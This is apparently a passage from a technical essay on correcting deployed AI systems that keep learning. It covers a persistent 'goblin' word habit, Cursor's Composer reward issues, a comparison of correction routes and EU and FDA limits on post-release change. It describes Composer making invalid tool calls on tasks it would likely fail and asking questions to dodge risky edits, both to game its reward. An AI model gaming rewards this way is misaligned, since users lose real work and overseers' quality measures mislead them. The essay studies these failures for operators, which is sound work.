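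*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* found almost no goblins in simple one-turn chats and took this as evidence that training wasn't the cause. OpenAI's investigation contradicts that conclusion. The habit of mentioning goblins appeared mostly in particular styles and products, which a few short questions couldn't cover.

### Generated data as a memory outside the weights

The habit persisted partly because OpenAI reuses its models' answers as training examples. Reinforcement learning made creature words more common, some of the resulting answers became data for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of training started from a model that used the words more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Deleting the reward does not remove these examples, which still reflect the old objective.

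A simple model shows how long such a memory lasts. Let s be the share of relevant fine-tuning examples that the previous model wrote, and let a be the factor by which reinforcement learning then multiplies the habit. People wrote the other examples, which contain the habit at its natural rate. If the new model copies its examples faithfully,

next rate = a × [s × current rate + (1 − s) × natural rate]

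With s = 0.8 and a = 1.5, the inherited part grows by 20% per generation, since 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. Removing the reward sets a to 1. The excess over the natural rate then shrinks by only 20% per generation, so about half of it remains after three generations. In effect, s is the forgetting factor of an adaptive filter that updates once per model release.

Filtering works much faster. If the operator removes 90% of the affected examples that the old model wrote, the next model inherits about 8% of the current rate instead of 80%. But the operator has to know what to filter out. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Filtering out every animal name would have removed useful text, and filtering out only "goblin" would have left much of the habit in place.

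Timing matters too, because fixing the training data doesn't correct a model that has already trained on the old data. OpenAI introduced its next numbered model, GPT-5.6, on June 26 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5*). A correction that had to wait for that model would have reached users more than three months after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality.

### Composer's broken tool calls and missing edits

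Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because it never received a negative reward for them.

The arithmetic of policy gradients suggests how discarding broken calls from training can make them more common. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and training compares each result with an average of 0.7 over all tasks. On a hard task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt averages 0.5 below that baseline, so training makes genuine attempts less likely. Discarded broken calls contribute nothing to training, but they become more common as genuine attempts become rarer, even though they are never rewarded. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this illustration, a broken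 call then scores 0.7 below the baseline, which is worse than the average for a genuine attempt.

*Steering RL Training*, which compared ways to stop models from cheating on coding tasks, supports Cursor's choice. It found that penalising detected cheating worked better than discarding it at every level of detector accuracy tested. However, an inaccurate detector harmed coding performance more when the cheating it flagged was penalised than when it was discarded. This was probably a small risk for Composer, since software can check whether a tool call is valid.

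The second trick was harder to detect. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues explain that a quirk in the reward kept favouring fewer edits, however rarely the model edited. Without intervention, the edit rate would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and revised the reward to stabilise the rate.

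The share of edits that users keep, a common measure of quality, would not have revealed this fault. Suppose Composer makes 60 easy edits, of which users keep 95%, and 40 hard ones, of which they keep 60%. Overall, they keep 81%. If the model stops attempting the hard edits, the figure rises to 95% even though the model does less work. Cursor tracks whether edits persist in users' code, and reports that real-time training of Composer 1.5 improved this measure by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. To interpret such a persistence figure, an operator also needs to know the number of edits.

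### Comparing the ways to correct a system

The three cases used prompt changes, a rollback, filtered data and revised rewards. An operator can also block bad answers with a separate filter or restart training from a checkpoint saved before the fault appeared.

| Route | Typical time to take effect | Reach | Side effects | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt change | Hours | Products that use the new prompt | May alter unrelated answers | Parameters, reward and training data |
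| Output filter | Hours if a detector exists | Outputs the detector recognises | Blocks some good answers | Parameters, reward and training data |
| Rollback | About a day for GPT-4o | Everything the update changed | Loses the update's improvements | Reward and training data |
| Retraining the current model | Days to months | All products, but perhaps only familiar situations | May change other behaviour | Unfiltered data and traces of the old habit |
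| Retraining from an earlier checkpoint | Usually longest | As above, without the later habit | Repeats lost training | Unfiltered data |

Prompt changes work best when the operator has already done the slower work of training the model to follow whatever policy the prompt contains. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to follow a written policy on when to ask for confirmation before acting on a user's computer. The policy is in the system message so that the company can change it quickly if it finds a problem.

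Filters and prompts can hide a fault that remains in the model. The system card's estimates of disallowed content cover the model alone, and OpenAI expects lower rates in real use because other safety layers catch some of it. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 without system-level safeguards to check the model's underlying behaviour. An operator needs results with these layers to know what users experience, and results without them to know which faults would return if a filter failed or another product used the model without it.

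In an online learner, hiding a fault can also stop training from correcting it. If a filter blocks a bad answer and the training program then discards the example, the answer receives no penalty, as happened with Composer's broken calls. The program should record the blocked answer as a failure. A prompt that suppresses the fault also prevents correction, because the revised reward can't penalise behaviour that no longer occurs.

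*Introducing Composer 2.5* describes Cursor's method for turning a written correction into a change of parameters. Its example is an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist, then continues successfully for hundreds of steps. The mistake barely affects the final reward. If it lowers the reward by 0.01 and rewards vary between sessions with a standard deviation of 0.5, the operator would need 5,000 sessions with the mistake and 5,000 without for the difference in average reward to equal one standard error.

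Cursor's program works much like SDPO, but it uses a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, in place of the user's reply. Training applies only to the turn with the mistake and moves the model towards the choices it would make with the hint. If the model follows an emergency prompt, an operator could use that prompt as the hint and later remove it.

If the operator rolls Composer back to last week's parameters but leaves the faulty reward in place, the model could learn the same behavior again in the next rounds of training. The operator should pause training or correct the reward before restarting the loop. It should also leave the withdrawn model's sessions out of training, because policy gradients need data from the model now in use.

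### A time budget for a correction

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 35 updates repaired GPT-4o. At one update per five-hour round, the same number would take Composer 175 hours, or a little over a week, though it might need more updates or fewer. A prompt change takes hours.

The options can be compared by users' exposure in full-rate hours. A full-rate hour is one hour with the fault at its original frequency. Suppose retraining reduces the fault steadily over the 175 hours, a prompt change after three hours removes 80% of what remains, and a rollback reaches users at a steady rate over 24 hours.

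| Response | Exposure in full-rate hours |
|---|---|
| Retraining alone | 88 |
| Prompt change, then retraining | 20 |
| Rollback alone | 12 |
| Prompt change and rollback | 5 |

Retraining could do much worse than this if long training had saturated the old behaviour. The fault would then continue almost unchanged until near the end of retraining, and exposure would be close to 175 hours, or about 37 hours with the prompt change.

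These totals start when the operator decides to act. OpenAI took about two days after the GPT-4o release to conclude that something was wrong, which would add 48 hours to every row. With a prompt change and a rollback ready, about 90% of the exposure would occur before the operator noticed the fault. Finding the cause of the goblin habit took roughly four months from the first measurement. In both cases, better monitoring would have saved more time than faster training.

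An operator who can write examples of the right behaviour, or use hints in simulated sessions, can also shorten the 175 hours, because many updates can then run without waiting for users. The operator must still check that the correction works with real users.

### Operating rules and what they cost

Before changing the reward, the operator should give the new version a number and attach it to every training record. The training program can then treat the revision as an announced change. This takes little effort, but it only works if engineers change the number whenever they change a weight in the reward. The version number should go to the training program and not into the model's prompt, because a capable model might use it to behave differently around revisions.

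At the same time, the operator should rescore old records where it can and delete any others that reinforce the old behaviour, although the system will also lose whatever else it learned from them. For a policy-gradient learner, this matters most for fine-tuning data and stored preference pairs.

Temporarily increasing the step size speeds up the response but adds noise that remains after the step size is reduced. If the one-parameter filter goes straight from a step size of 0.1 back to 0.01, the leftover fluctuation takes 69 updates to halve. Reducing the step size gradually, as a Kalman filter does, avoids most of this leftover noise. In a large model, big steps can also damage unrelated abilities, so the operator should keep the last checkpoint from before the revision.

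Resetting the optimiser matters more in a slow loop than the optimiser's usual settings suggest. If each five-hour round made only one update, the 1,000 or so updates in Adam's average of squared gradients would span seven months of training, most of it under the old objective. Clearing the averages speeds up the correction, but some of that gain is lost because the steps have to be small while the averages rebuild. A shorter average would rebuild sooner but be noisier.

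A busy service can keep exploring on a very small share of its requests. Tab handles 400 million requests a day, so exploring on one in 100,000 gives 4,000 trials a day, enough to measure a 30% acceptance rate with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. A product with 10,000 requests a day would have to explore on 40% of them for the same precision. Where a mistake could cause serious harm, the trials are better run in simulation, although it may not predict accurately how people react.

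If training penalises distance from a reference model that already has the unwanted habit, the operator can switch to an older reference model. But the penalty will then also pull the system away from skills it has learned since, and the older model may have faults of its own. Someone has to test the older model before training starts.

Operators also need to space revisions, by about six days in the earlier example at Composer's pace. A second fault may therefore have to wait, unless a prompt change can contain it. Releasing changes one at a time would also have made the GPT-4o fault easier to trace. When an operator must combine ten changes, it can train ten more versions that each leave one out. This takes a lot of compute, but far less than training all 1,024 combinations. It can still miss a fault that either of two pairs of changes would cause.

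Finally, tests must cover situations that the correction did not. For the goblins this meant checking answers without the Nerdy prompt, and for Composer it meant counting the edits the model no longer made. More tests can rule out rarer faults. If 3,000 independent answers contain no instance of a fault, the operator can be about 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 0.1% of answers to prompts of that kind, but the result is little evidence about other kinds of prompt. Running all the tests after every round also lengthens each round. An operator might run a short set each time and the full set before wide release, though some intermediate checkpoints would then be tested less.

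### Legal limits on change after release

EU and US law limits how far some systems may change without a new review. The strictest rules cover high-stakes uses, so they would not normally apply to a coding assistant.

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the documents for the first assessment. Routine learning within those limits can therefore continue without waiting for a new assessment, but an unforeseen change of objective may require one if it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

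Article 20 of the Act also requires a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules to take corrective action immediately, disabling or withdrawing the system if necessary. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which covers feedback loops like the one in OpenAI's fine-tuning data. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

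The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a *predetermined change control plan*. In its guidance, the agency asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes, including automatic ones, without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

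A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new submission. For the common 510(k) route, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, counting only its own review time, which is about twelve times as long as the 35 training rounds took. A maker that expects to adjust a reward would therefore benefit from specifying the permitted range of weights and the tests for each revision in its first plan.
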